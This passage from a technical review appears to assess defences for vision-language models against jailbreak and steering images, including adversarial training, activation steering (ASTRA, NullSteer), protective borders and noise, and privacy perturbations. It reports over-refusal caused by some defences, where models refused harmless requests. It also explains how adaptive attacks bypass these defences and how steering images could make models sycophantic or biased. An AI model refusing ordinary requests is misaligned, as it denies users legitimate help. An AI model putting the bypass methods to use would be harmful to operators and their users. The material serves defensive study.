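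Malik and colleagues also report that applying strong random transformations to an image just before an ordinary model reads it raised the model's accuracy under attack to the level of the robust models. Their attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations, so they are an easy alternative to a robust model only while the attacker doesn't adapt.

### When the attacker can change every pixel

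All this training assumes small perturbations, while the published VISOR images use the full budget of 255/255. A simple bound shows how little the training promises there. Suppose it kept the encoder's output from moving by more than a distance $d$ whenever the pixels change by at most 4/255. An attacker who can turn black pixels white can cover that range in 64 such steps, so

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\| \le 64\,d$$

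A perturbation limit 64 times as large may not restrict the attacker. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness even within the smaller limit, because PGD searches for the worst perturbation and can miss it. A useful encoder also can't ignore arbitrary changes, because changing every pixel can turn a picture into a picture of something else.

In practice, robustness extends somewhat beyond the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues used the universal jailbreak method of Qi, Henderson and colleagues to attack LLaVA-1.5, then counted how many of 40 harmful prompts led to harmful answers.

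| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The attack had almost no effect on the FARE model with perturbations up to 32/255, eight times the size used in training. At 64/255 it began to work, raising the number of harmful answers from 13 without the attack to 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because better attacks may exist. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports tests up to 128/255, about half the colour range. At that level, the original encoder led to 503 toxic outputs and the best robust encoder to 137. Identity attacks and threats remained a problem for every model.

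These tests don't go as high as 255/255, and they measure toxic or harmful text rather than a shift towards agreement. They make it plausible that a robust encoder would weaken an unconstrained steering image, but not that it would stop one. There is a stronger case for using adversarial training against a doctored payslip, because the image has to stay close to a real payslip.

Robust training may also make attacks easier to see. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that attack images made for Δ²LLaVA with a perturbation limit of 16/255 contained parts of the target sentence as visible text. Apparently, when a model ignores fine noise, an attack has to add meaningful content to the image, and a content filter can read text. It is not known what would appear in an image optimised to make a model more agreeable.

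### Subtracting a harmful direction while the model runs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, so an operator without it needs a supplier who has already done the training. Correcting the activations at runtime takes much less computing. The operator finds a direction associated with harmful answers and pushes the activations away from it. This defence uses the kind of steering that Panickssery and colleagues introduced.

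ASTRA, from Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, gets its direction from attacked images. The researchers made 16 of these with PGD. For each, they hid random sets of visual tokens 96 times and recorded how likely the model was to begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". A linear model fitted to these results estimated how much each token contributed, and they took the 15 tokens with the largest contributions. The steering vector is the average difference that those tokens make to the activation at the last position, when the image comes with an empty user query:

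$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big(a(x) - a(\operatorname{Mask}(x))\Big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of attacked images and $\operatorname{Mask}(x)$ is the image with the 15 tokens hidden. Subtracting a fixed amount of $v$ from every activation would also disturb harmless conversations, so ASTRA varies the amount:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{(h-h_0)^{\top}v}{\|h-h_0\|\,\|v\|}\,\|h\|,\;0\right)\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

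The fraction is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the activation's offset from $h_0$, the average activation over ordinary image questions. ASTRA subtracts $h_0$ because activations tend to cluster far from the origin, which makes their angles to $v$ similar. If the cosine is zero or negative, ASTRA leaves the activation unchanged. With $\alpha = 7$, the value used for the open model Qwen2-VL, a cosine of 0.05 means subtracting a vector along $v$ that is 35% as long as the activation. Removing only the harmful component would normally take a much smaller subtraction, so ASTRA pushes the model well past neutral.

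### Leaving harmless inputs alone

NullSteer aims to correct only in directions that harmless inputs don't use. Researchers had already used this constraint to teach networks new tasks without disturbing old ones. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, collect activations from harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and decompose $H_bH_b^{\top}$ into perpendicular directions. Directions with eigenvalues near zero are ones that the harmless activations hardly use. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection and the correction are

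$$P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda\,\tilde\Delta\,P\,h$$

Suppose activations had only three coordinates and harmless inputs always had a zero in the third. The activation (3, 1, 0) would then stay unchanged, because $Ph$ is zero. For (3, 1, 2), $Ph$ is (0, 0, 2), which the matrix $\tilde\Delta$ maps to a shift towards refusal, scaled by $\lambda$. Zhu and colleagues fit $\tilde\Delta$ on 96 harmful examples.

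They describe this as a theoretical guarantee that utility survives, but the guarantee covers only activations made up of directions in $H_b$. In their tests, utility levelled off at about eight harmless activations, and eight vectors can span at most eight of the thousands of dimensions in these models. The activation from a new harmless question will usually fall partly outside that span and receive some correction. The guarantee doesn't establish whether this correction does damage, so that has to be measured.

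One term in the printed objective for $\tilde\Delta$ also has the wrong sign, so it pulls the correction towards the harmful directions that the correction should suppress. A version that relied on this term without the refusal target still reduced jailbreaks to 8.6% on MiniGPT-4, so the code presumably uses the correct sign.

### How well runtime correction works

Both papers used the same test design. The researchers used PGD to make 30 attacked test images, separate from the 16 used to build the corrections, and tried 110 harmful requests with them. The table gives the percentage of requests the model fulfilled when the attack could change pixels without limit. In the last column, the attacker knew ASTRA's vector, baseline and strength and optimised the attack against the defended model.

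| Model | Ordinary photo, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, ASTRA | Attack, NullSteer | Adaptive attack, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.6 | 53.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.0 | 76.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13.6 | 53.6 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 32.7 |

Both methods worked well against attackers who ignored the defence. With either defence, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 fulfilled fewer harmful requests under attack than they did undefended with an ordinary photograph. NullSteer's lead of about two points is small, roughly two requests out of 110, but it may be real because NullSteer led in all twelve combinations of model and budget.

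The defences also did little harm to the models' ordinary performance. ASTRA lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet from 32.6 to 30.6, and NullSteer lowered it to 31.2. Their other scores on MM-Vet and MMBench fell by half a point or less, or rose slightly. Neither method made the models refuse more of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of prompts that cautious models often reject by mistake. ASTRA added almost no time per token. JailGuard, the detector that compares the model's answers to altered copies of an input, matched ASTRA's 15.5% on Qwen2-VL but is much slower. ASTRA's utility tests used only 100 questions from MM-Vet and 200 from MMBench, too few to detect a loss of a point or two.

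ASTRA's vectors also worked against attacks they weren't built from. A vector made from images attacked with a pixel budget of 16/255 cut the success rate of a text-only jailbreak on LLaVA-1.5 from 92.7% to 14.6%. Wang, Wang and Zhang suggest that different jailbreaks move the model along a common harmful direction. However, vectors built from unconstrained images worked less well against attacks with a pixel budget. The main results above matched the vector to the attack, but an operator doesn't know in advance which budget an attacker will choose.

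Adaptive attacks regained much of the success rate that the defence had removed. On Qwen2-VL they succeeded 69.1% of the time, close to the 76.4% without any defence, so the researchers' description of robust protection "in most cases" is generous for that model. NullSteer did somewhat better in an adaptive test on MiniGPT-4 at 64/255, where attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% against ASTRA and 49.1% without a defence. *SteerProbe* (September 2026) introduced an attack that learned to bypass three steering defences and raised the average rate of harmful answers from 7.43% to 18.36%. There seems to be no published reply.

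### When the image pushes a different behaviour

A VISOR image that lowers refusal is the most favourable case for these defences, because it probably moves the model in much the same direction as a jailbreak. Suppose the image adds a push of size $s$ along a direction $u$, and the defence removes the part of the push that lies along its own direction $w$. If both have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$, the push that remains along $u$ is

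$$s\,(1-c^2)$$

At a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the push remains. At 0.5, 75% remains, and at 0 the defence removes nothing. ASTRA subtracts more than this simple removal would, which could make up for a poor match, but it would also push the model further along $w$, where there was no attack to counter.

The defence's success depends heavily on the choice of direction. When Wang, Wang and Zhang replaced their vector with a random one on Qwen2-VL, the unconstrained attack succeeded 76.4% of the time, the same as with no defence. A refusal vector built from text using Panickssery and colleagues' method left the rate at 52.7%. Evidently, a vector can represent the right behaviour but still be a poor match for the change that an image makes to the model's activations. VISOR may be an exception, since its images are optimised to reproduce a text-derived vector, and a defender who guessed that vector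 would have a good match.

An image that makes a model agree with its users, or makes a loan screener give less weight to debt, need not move the activations along a harmful direction at all. ASTRA would then see a cosine near zero and do nothing. NullSteer has a more basic difficulty, because agreeing is something models do all the time in harmless conversations. If the direction of agreement lies among those that harmless inputs use, then $Pu = 0$ and

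$$P(h + s\,u) = Ph$$

so the correction is the same with or without the attack. The property that protects ordinary answers also protects the attacker's push. Neither method would help against an image that makes a shop's assistant refuse honest customers, either. ASTRA corrects only towards less harm, and NullSteer's corrections push towards refusal, so they could only make the problem worse.

Timing could also matter. ASTRA corrects only the activations of newly generated tokens, not those of the input. But the model computes the first word of its answer from the activation at the end of the input, which is the one VISOR steers. If ASTRA works exactly as described, it would not affect a one-word answer such as "approve".

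An operator could use the same kind of contrasting questions as an attacker to build a correction for agreement, then put it into ASTRA's formula. Deciding when to apply it would be harder. A bank's loan screener should agree with an applicant whose papers are in order, and since $h_0$ is an average, some honest applications will lie on the agreeable side of it. Correcting those would bias the screener against applicants. Before choosing $\alpha$, the operator would need to measure how far genuine approvals move along the agreement direction. As with a projection detector, the operator would also need a separate vector for every other behaviour.

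## Can an operator add a protective image of its own?

ASTRA and NullSteer have to overwrite the model's activations during every answer. A protective image avoids this in the same way as VISOR. The operator optimises some pixels once, with access to a model, and then adds them to every picture that users send, so running the defence takes almost no extra computation.

The protective images tested so far aim to make models refuse harmful requests. Their makers tested them mainly on jailbreaks that show or spell out something harmful, and in a few cases on jailbreak images with optimised pixels. No one seems to have published a test against VISOR-type images.

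### Reversing the attacker's goal

Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UNIGUARD*, reversed the objective of the universal jailbreak by Qi, Henderson and colleagues, which made derogatory sentences more likely. UniGuard searches for noise $\delta$ that makes harmful sentences less likely when someone adds it to such a jailbreak image $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{c \in C} \log p\big(c \mid x_{\text{adv}} + \delta\big)$$

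The set $C$ contains 574 harmful sentences, and the optimiser is PGD with a budget of up to 64/255. The operator then adds the same noise to every incoming picture and includes a short text, either an optimised string of tokens or the plain instruction "DO NOT include harmful content in your response".

ESIII (Embedding Security Instructions Into Images) rewards safe text instead of penalising harmful text. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tit-for-Tat*, start from a blank image and optimise it until a model that has to describe it recites safety instructions, such as "Safety takes the highest priority". With $t_d$ as the request for a description and $s_j$ as the instructions, they minimise

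$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\sum_{j} \log p\big(s_j \mid t_d, \delta\big)$$

The operator adds the resulting pixel values to the user's picture, clips any sums outside the colour range, and puts the written instructions before the user's text.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, attacks from MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that rely on pictures, succeeded 78.3% of the time without a defence. The rate fell to 67.3% with the written instructions alone, 10.5% with the image alone and 5.2% with both. The image therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction, although the written instructions may have been a weak comparison. AdaShield, a defence made entirely of text, cut the rate to 12.8% in the same tests. But it made the model overcautious, with only 66.1% of harmless requests getting an acceptable answer, compared with 91.4% for ESIII and 95.6% for the undefended model.

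Hao and colleagues also tried ESIII on jailbreak images optimised with Qi and colleagues' method. The attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 62.0% to 1.4%. They suggest that the protective pixels may make the model more careful, or that adding them may disturb the attacker's finely tuned pixels, as purification does.

The UniGuard results give some support to the second explanation. Against unconstrained jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5, the trained noise at 64/255 cut the attack success rate from 81.6% to 38.8%. This was no better than ordinary image processing, since a simple blur cut the rate to 39.0% and heavy compression to 37.7%. Oh and colleagues reached 25.2% only by adding the optimised text to the noise. They did not compare this with compression plus the same text, which might have done as well.

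### A border trained on activations

Noise spread over a whole picture can hide small details, and Hao and colleagues warn that ESIII may reduce accuracy on tiny objects and detailed questions. A tighter limit on the noise does less damage but leaves the defender fewer patterns to choose from. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, avoid this conflict by shrinking the picture and surrounding it with a border 30 pixels wide on each side. The border is filled with trained pixels, which can take any value.

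LLaVA-1.5 takes an input of 336 by 336 pixels, and the border shrinks the picture to 276 by 276. The border covers about a third of the input area and completely fills 176 of the 576 patches that become visual tokens. It doesn't overwrite any part of the picture, but it makes the digits on a payslip, for example, 18% smaller.

DAVSP also has a different training target. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on output text often produces shallow refusals, in which a model apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. They therefore train the border mainly on activations, as VISOR does. The first step is to find a harmfulness vector from 470 harmful requests that the model reliably refuses and 470 harmless ones. With $\bar a_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$ as the average activations at the last input token, the vector is

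$$v = \frac{\bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}}{\big\|\bar a_{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}\big\|}$$

They measure it at a middle layer, layer 20 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The score of a new input $x$ is the projection of its activation onto the vector, $s(x) = v \cdot h(x)$. A high score means the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses.

The obvious objective would be to raise the score as far as possible for harmful requests and lower it as far as possible for harmless ones. In early experiments, this severely damaged the model's ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that an objective without limits suppresses the activations for harmless inputs too much. They therefore set two margins, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, equal to the average scores of the harmful and harmless requests used to build the vector. For a batch of $B$ inputs,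 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} = \frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{x\ \text{harmful}} \max\big(0,\ \mu_+ - s(x)\big) + \sum_{x\ \text{harmless}} \max\big(0,\ s(x) - \mu_-\big)\Big]$$

If $\mu_+$ is 10 and $\mu_-$ is 2, a harmful request that scores 7 adds 3 to the sum, and so does a harmless request that scores 5. A harmful request that scores 12 and a harmless one that scores 1 add nothing, so the sum doesn't push their scores any further during training. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the correct output text.

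This is harder than VISOR's task, which is to produce the same shift on every prompt. In the example, a border that raised all scores by 3 would move the harmful request from 7 to 10 and remove its loss. It would also move the harmless request from 5 to 8 and double its loss, so the total loss would stay the same. To reduce the total, the border has to affect the activations differently depending on the request.

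The margins also leave only a small buffer against a steering image. Training stops raising a harmful request's score once it reaches 10, so the model might comply if an attacker's image then lowered the score by 4. UniGuard trains its noise on top of a jailbreak image, whereas DAVSP's training set consists of 600 harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench and 100 harmless ones from MM-Vet. Adding steering images to that set might give the border a larger buffer.

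### Gains and losses on LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Their hardest test was FigStep, a set of 500 images of unfinished typed text that the model is asked to complete with harmful content. They paired every image method with the same text prompt, AdaShield-S, a manually written instruction to examine the input step by step and refuse if it is harmful. The first two columns of results show the percentage of harmful requests that the model resisted, and the others show scores on ordinary tasks.

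| Defence | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 65.5 | 39.2 | 1818 | 69.8 |
| Text prompt only | 44.2 | 82.0 | 38.7 | 1538 | 63.6 |
| Text prompt and UniGuard noise | 46.8 | 88.7 | 29.9 | 1356 | 49.7 |
| Text prompt and ESIII noise | 70.8 | 92.0 | 37.6 | 1403 | 56.5 |
| Text prompt and DAVSP border | 84.2 | 98.7 | 39.1 | 1602 | 63.6 |

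DAVSP raised resistance on FigStep from 43.0% to 84.2%. The text prompt alone added only 1.2 points, so nearly all of this gain came from the border. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, classified each answer as harmful or not. For the version of *DAVSP* presented at AAAI (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student authors checked 130 of the answers and agreed with the model's classification 96% of the time.

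DAVSP made the model worse at ordinary use, lowering its score on MME, a test of perception and reasoning, by 12%, from 1818 to 1602. Almost the whole loss was in perception. The border probably isn't the main cause, because the score was even lower, at 1538, with the text prompt alone. The MM-Vet score barely changed, but this is weaker evidence that DAVSP preserves utility, since the border's harmless training examples came from the same benchmark.

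UniGuard caused the largest losses, reducing LLaVA's scores on MM-Vet and MME by about a quarter and cutting Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score in half, from 63.2 to 32.0. Oh and colleagues had measured much smaller losses on LLaVA. Its accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, fell from 82.0% to 81.8% with the optimised text and to 77.2% with the plain instruction. Part of the gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues replaced UniGuard's text with AdaShield-S. The noise budget also matters, and Oh and colleagues warn that 64/255 can reduce accuracy. ESIII likewise did better in its developers' tests, where LLaVA's MM-Vet score rose from 36.8 to 38.1.

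To separate the effects of the border and the activation loss, Zhang and colleagues trained versions without one or both of them. Noise over the whole picture, trained only on output text, gave 59.2% resistance on FigStep. Adding the activation loss raised this to 76.2%, replacing the noise with a border raised it to 67.0%, and doing both raised it to 84.2%. The activation loss therefore added about 17 points and the border about 8. The border mattered more for ordinary use, raising the MME score by 58 points without the activation loss and by 86 with it.

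They also tested the harmfulness vector by editing activations directly. Raising every score below $\mu_+$ to that level increased resistance on FigStep from 43.0% to 70.4%, and lowering scores to $\mu_-$ reduced it to 38.6%. This is good evidence that the vector affects refusal and doesn't just correlate with it. The trained border did better than the direct edit, perhaps because it influences all layers and its training also uses output text.

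### Using the border on another model

An operator that rents a closed model can't train a border on it, so it needs a border trained on an open model that also works on the closed one. Zhang and colleagues trained a border on LLaVA-1.5-13B and used it unchanged on three other open models. They also report results for the text prompt without the border, which show how much the border adds. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests resisted. The MM-SafetyBench figures are for the version that combines a generated picture with typed text.

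| Model and test | No defence | Text prompt | Text prompt and transferred border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 62.77 | 96.42 | 96.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, FigStep | 73.60 | 96.80 | 98.00 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 60.98 | 89.73 | 90.07 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, FigStep | 58.00 | 67.40 | 70.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-SafetyBench | 58.45 | 98.72 | 99.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, FigStep | 44.80 | 99.40 | 100.00 |

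The transferred border adds little to the protection from the text prompt, averaging 0.6 points across all twelve combinations of model and test. On Qwen2-VL, the two together raise resistance on MM-SafetyBench by 34 points compared with no defence, but the text prompt accounts for all except 0.47 points of that, or about seven requests out of roughly 1,480. On another version of MM-SafetyBench, which has only typed text, the border lowered DeepSeek-VL's resistance from 95.07% to 94.53%.

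The border could add little on two of the models because the text prompt already stopped almost every attack. DeepSeek-VL is a better test on FigStep, where the text prompt left about a third of attacks working. The border added only 3 points there, compared with 40 points over the same prompt on the same test for the model it was trained for. Most of the protection that carries over between models therefore comes from the text prompt, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that DAVSP generalises well.

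Hao and colleagues report that ESIII images trained on any one of three models also protected the other two. They kept the written instructions in place, but those instructions had little effect alone in their tests, so some of the protection probably came from the pixels. UniGuard, developed on LLaVA, cut the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 37.2% to 25.0%, also with its text included. DAVSP's evidence for closed models is a case study in which GPT-4o refused some harmful requests. An operator that can't train on the model it uses should therefore try a better text prompt first.

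### Attackers who prepare for the border

Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can only send queries and read the answers. They exclude white-box attacks as "rarely applicable in practical deployment scenarios" such as hosted services. This assumption doesn't fit steering images well, because an attacker can optimise an image offline using open weights and then upload it as an ordinary file.

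One white-box stress test, on LLaVA-1.5-13B, used 100 queries from MM-SafetyBench and images optimised by a method that applies random resizing and similar changes during the search. The model resisted 93% of the attacks with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels. A 12-point gap on 100 queries is unlikely to be chance, so the training itself probably helped, beyond the effect of shrinking the picture.

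However, Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they optimised the attack images with the border in place. If they didn't, the test measures how well the border disrupts attack images that weren't optimised against it. They also give no result for the same attack without a border, which would show how strong the attack was.

An adaptive attack would be simple to set up. With $m$ marking the border area and $\delta$ the border's pixels, the attacker looks for a picture $x$ that minimises

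$$\mathcal{L}\big(m \odot \delta + \operatorname{Resize}(x)\big)$$

Gradients pass through both the resizing of the picture and its pasting into the border, so PGD works as before. The attacker needs the border, which an operator can keep secret. But Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker could train several borders and optimise one picture to work with all of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a picture would work with a border the attacker had never seen.

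The tests of UniGuard and ESIII on optimised jailbreak images leave open whether either defence would withstand attacks optimised against it, because neither paper describes such attacks. In the UniGuard paper, Oh and colleagues assume that only developers and administrators can see the final input. Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) found in *Defense-to-Attack* that attackers can even use weak defensive patterns in jailbreaks.

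### Always on or only on demand

An operator can limit the side effects for honest users by adding the border only to suspicious requests. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ECSO, the filter that replaces suspicious images with captions. Their on-demand version adds the border only after ECSO judges the first answer unsafe, while their always-on version adds it to every image before ECSO starts.

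| Setup on LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep attacks resisted (%) | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.0 | 1798 |
| ECSO only | 80.8 | 1821 |
| DAVSP only | 84.2 | 1602 |
| DAVSP on demand, with ECSO | 86.8 | 1822 |
| DAVSP always on, with ECSO | 94.2 | 1602 |

The undefended MME score is 20 points lower here than in the main comparison, which suggests that differences of that size mean little. Using the border on demand raises ECSO's resistance by 6 points, with no measurable loss on ordinary questions. Leaving it on all the time adds more than 13 points but lowers the MME score by about 220. A public chatbot would probably do better with the border on demand. A service that rarely needs fine visual detail could leave it on.

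Adding the border on demand can protect the model only when ECSO flags an answer, and ECSO's results are uneven. In tests by Hao and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA only from 78.3% to 73.5%. It also more than doubled the time taken to answer a harmless question, from 1.8 to 4.1 seconds, whereas ESIII added almost no time. ECSO does not flag sycophantic answers, so the border would never appear for those.

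Leaving the border on wouldn't necessarily reduce flattery either. The border is trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and sycophantic answers usually follow harmless questions. It would therefore tend to keep the score low, which does nothing to reduce agreement. An operator would need a border trained on a different direction, with examples of when agreement is right and when it isn't.

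### An independent test of over-refusal

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) tested another group's related defence, Attack-as-Defense, which combines a protective perturbation with a written safety prompt (Li, Wang and Fang, 2025). The jailbreaks were three-panel comics, with no optimised pixels, in which the model is asked to finish a story with harmful content. The benchmark also puts harmless requests on similar topics into the same comics to measure unnecessary refusals.

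Across 20 models, Attack-as-Defense reduced harmful answers in most cases. On the two versions of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, it cut the attack success rate by more than 80% in relative terms. The Gemini models remained vulnerable, especially Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on which the comics had succeeded for 90.5% of harmful goals without a defence. Gemini's weights aren't public, so the perturbation must have come from another model and may have transferred badly. But AdaShield, which doesn't use a perturbation, also failed to protect Gemini, so poor transfer may not be the full explanation.

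On five open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the defence raised refusals of harmless goals by more than 80 percentage points, from starting levels between 0% and 13%. Some smaller models answered "I am sorry" to a comic about how to introduce yourself. These figures overstate how often a user would meet a refusal, because a goal counts as refused if the model rejects any of its comic versions. The scoring also treats words such as "sorry" or "cannot" in the first sentence as signs of refusal, though they can appear in a helpful answer.

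AdaShield, which uses only text, caused similar problems, so the perturbation may not be the cause. Attack-as-Defense often let through slightly fewer attacks than AdaShield and generally refused less often. The perturbation might have helped a little, but the two defences also use different text, and Tan and colleagues didn't test the perturbation by itself.

This result fits poorly with the high rates of acceptable answers that Hao and colleagues report for ESIII. The methods differ, so it doesn't directly contradict them. But developers usually test for over-refusal on ordinary questions, while the comics paired harmless requests with a format that attackers also use. A bank customer's question about how to report fraud is closer to the comics than to a benchmark question about a photograph of a street.

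### Images for fairness and politeness

HiddenLayer's post on VISOR proposes using protective images more broadly, such as a "fairness" image or a "politeness" image. There seems to be no published test of either in a working system. VISOR images raised refusal but barely raised sycophancy, so a method that works for one behaviour may not work for another.

Politeness is the easier of the two. An operator wants it on every request, so a VISOR image is suitable because it pushes the model the same way each time. But the operator could also give the model a written instruction to be polite, so the image would be worth the trouble only if it worked better than that.

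Fairness is harder to express as a direction in activation space. To build a steering vector, the operator needs pairs of answers, one fair and one unfair. But whether a loan decision is fair often depends on how the system treats other applicants, which a single answer doesn't show. An image that made the screener more lenient towards everyone could leave the gap in approval rates between two groups unchanged. The operator would have to submit matched applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, and check whether the image narrows that gap.

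The operator also needs somewhere to put the protective image. In the VISOR tests the steering image was the only picture, but a loan screener needs the image input for the payslip. An operator could send the protective image as a second picture or train it as a border around the payslip. The published VISOR results cover neither option, and DAVSP covers the border only for refusing harmful requests.

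## Can people protect their own photographs by steering the models that read them?

People who post photographs online can only protect them from VLMs by changing them before posting. They don't control which VLM will read a photograph or what anyone will ask about it, and they can't retrain the model or put a border around its input, as an operator can. One reason to change a photograph is that VLMs readily describe strangers. A VLM asked to describe a picture can reply with "a young Asian woman with brown eyes", and it will often answer a direct question about someone's race.

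Xing and colleagues designed PrivMark to hide traits such as age and race from VLMs, even when the photograph's owner has no access to the model that will later read it. To make the changes, the owner needs white-box access to at least one open model.

### Two steering directions in one perturbation

PrivMark uses one steering vector for volunteering a person's traits in a description and another for answering direct questions about those traits. Each vector comes from contrasting pairs of answers. For descriptions, one answer might mention "a person sitting on a park bench" while the other adds the person's age, race and eye colour. For direct questions, one answer refuses and the other complies. Xing and colleagues used about 4,400 pairs for descriptions and 4,500 for direct questions, and averaged the difference in activations over the words of each answer.

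The two vectors were nearly orthogonal in all three models tested (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3), so pushing a model along one hardly moves it along the other. A direction halfway between two orthogonal vectors still has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the paper's argument that no single direction could serve both purposes is too strong. Separate targets still make sense, because PrivMark steers the two behaviours at different token positions $T_c$. It steers descriptions at every position from the first image token to the end of the prompt, and refusals only at the last position, just before the answer begins.

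Let $\Delta h^{(l)}_t$ be the change that the perturbation $\delta$ causes in the activation at layer $l$ and position $t$. For each behaviour $c$, PrivMark minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta) = -\sum_{l}\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\cos\big(\Delta h^{(l)}_t,\; v^{(l)}_c\big)$$

VISOR aims for a particular point in activation space, which a small perturbation often can't reach. PrivMark asks only for the right direction. However, the cosine takes no account of length. A shift of 3 units along the vector and 4 units across it has a cosine of 0.6, and so does a shift of 6 and 8, which moves the model twice as far in unintended directions. A penalty limits the sideways part, with $\hat v$ as the steering vector scaled to length 1:

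$$\mathcal{L}^{\perp}_c(\delta) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\Big\|\Delta h^{(l)}_t - \big(\Delta h^{(l)}_t\cdot \hat v^{(l)}_c\big)\,\hat v^{(l)}_c\Big\|^2$$

In the example, the penalty rises from 16 to 64. The full objective adds the losses for both behaviours and gives the penalties a weight of 0.1:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{desc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 0.1\,\big(\mathcal{L}^{\perp}_{\text{desc}} + \mathcal{L}^{\perp}_{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

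PGD solves this in 100 steps with a budget of 26/255, which takes 12 to 15 seconds per photograph on a data-centre processor. A small network, trained in advance for each model, supplies the starting pattern. Starting from zero instead lowered both kinds of protection by 4 to 8 points.

### How much PrivMark hides

Xing and colleagues tested PrivMark on 400 photographs of people. For each photograph, they asked for three descriptions and asked one direct question about a trait, making 1,600 questions in total. Suppression is the percentage fall in the number of trait words from the model's descriptions of the unaltered photographs. To measure utility, they gave separate pictures from OK-VQA their own perturbations and asked questions unrelated to the traits. All figures in the table are percentages.

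| Model | Perturbation | Trait words suppressed | Direct questions refused | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 0 | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Descriptions only | 59.8 | – | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Refusals only | – | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Both | 47.8 | 53.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 0 | 9.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Descriptions only | 69.4 | – | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Refusals only | – | 56.7 | 51.9 |
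| Qwen2.5-VL | Both | 58.8 | 43.7 | 40.3 |
| InternVL3 | None | 0 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| InternVL3 | Descriptions only | 85.9 | – | 45.5 |
| InternVL3 | Refusals only | – | 85.7 | 54.4 |

The perturbation with the best result, 85.9% suppression on InternVL3, also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by a quarter. It was made only for descriptions, although the paper's abstract presents its result alongside the claim that one perturbation carries both directions. Perturbations that did carry both were weaker and reduced ordinary accuracy by 30% to 36%, and the paper reports no such result for InternVL3.

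The combined perturbation still did better than adding both vectors directly to the activations, which left LLaVA-1.5 with 25.4% accuracy and a refusal rate of only 20.1%. Xing and colleagues attribute this to interference between the vectors. But orthogonal vectors don't cancel each other out, so their combined effect may have been strong enough to damage the model.

Suppression also overstates how much privacy the owner gains. If a description contains two gendered words instead of five, suppression is 60%, but the reader still learns the person's gender. Gender was the hardest trait to hide on LLaVA-1.5, with 23.3% suppression. The word lists also miss phrases such as "in her thirties". When a language model counted disclosures instead, suppression on InternVL3 was 77.6%.

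Part of the effect on Qwen2.5-VL came from degrading the picture. Random noise held to the same size limit removed 44.9% of the trait words, so steering added less than 25 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3, noise removed only 1.5% and 7.0%, so steering accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

The perturbation also shows up in the model's descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 described one protected street scene as "a colorful, pixelated photo" and no longer mentioned the bus and traffic lights. The refusal perturbation alone is a better trade-off, because on LLaVA-1.5 it also works at 8/255, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. An owner who mainly worries about direct questions could use that version, though descriptions will still mention traits.

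### Photographs read by other models

The owner of a photograph can't know which model will read it, so Xing and colleagues made perturbations using either LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen2.5-VL and tested each set, unchanged, on seven other models. The table shows the percentage of trait words the perturbations suppressed in the models' descriptions.

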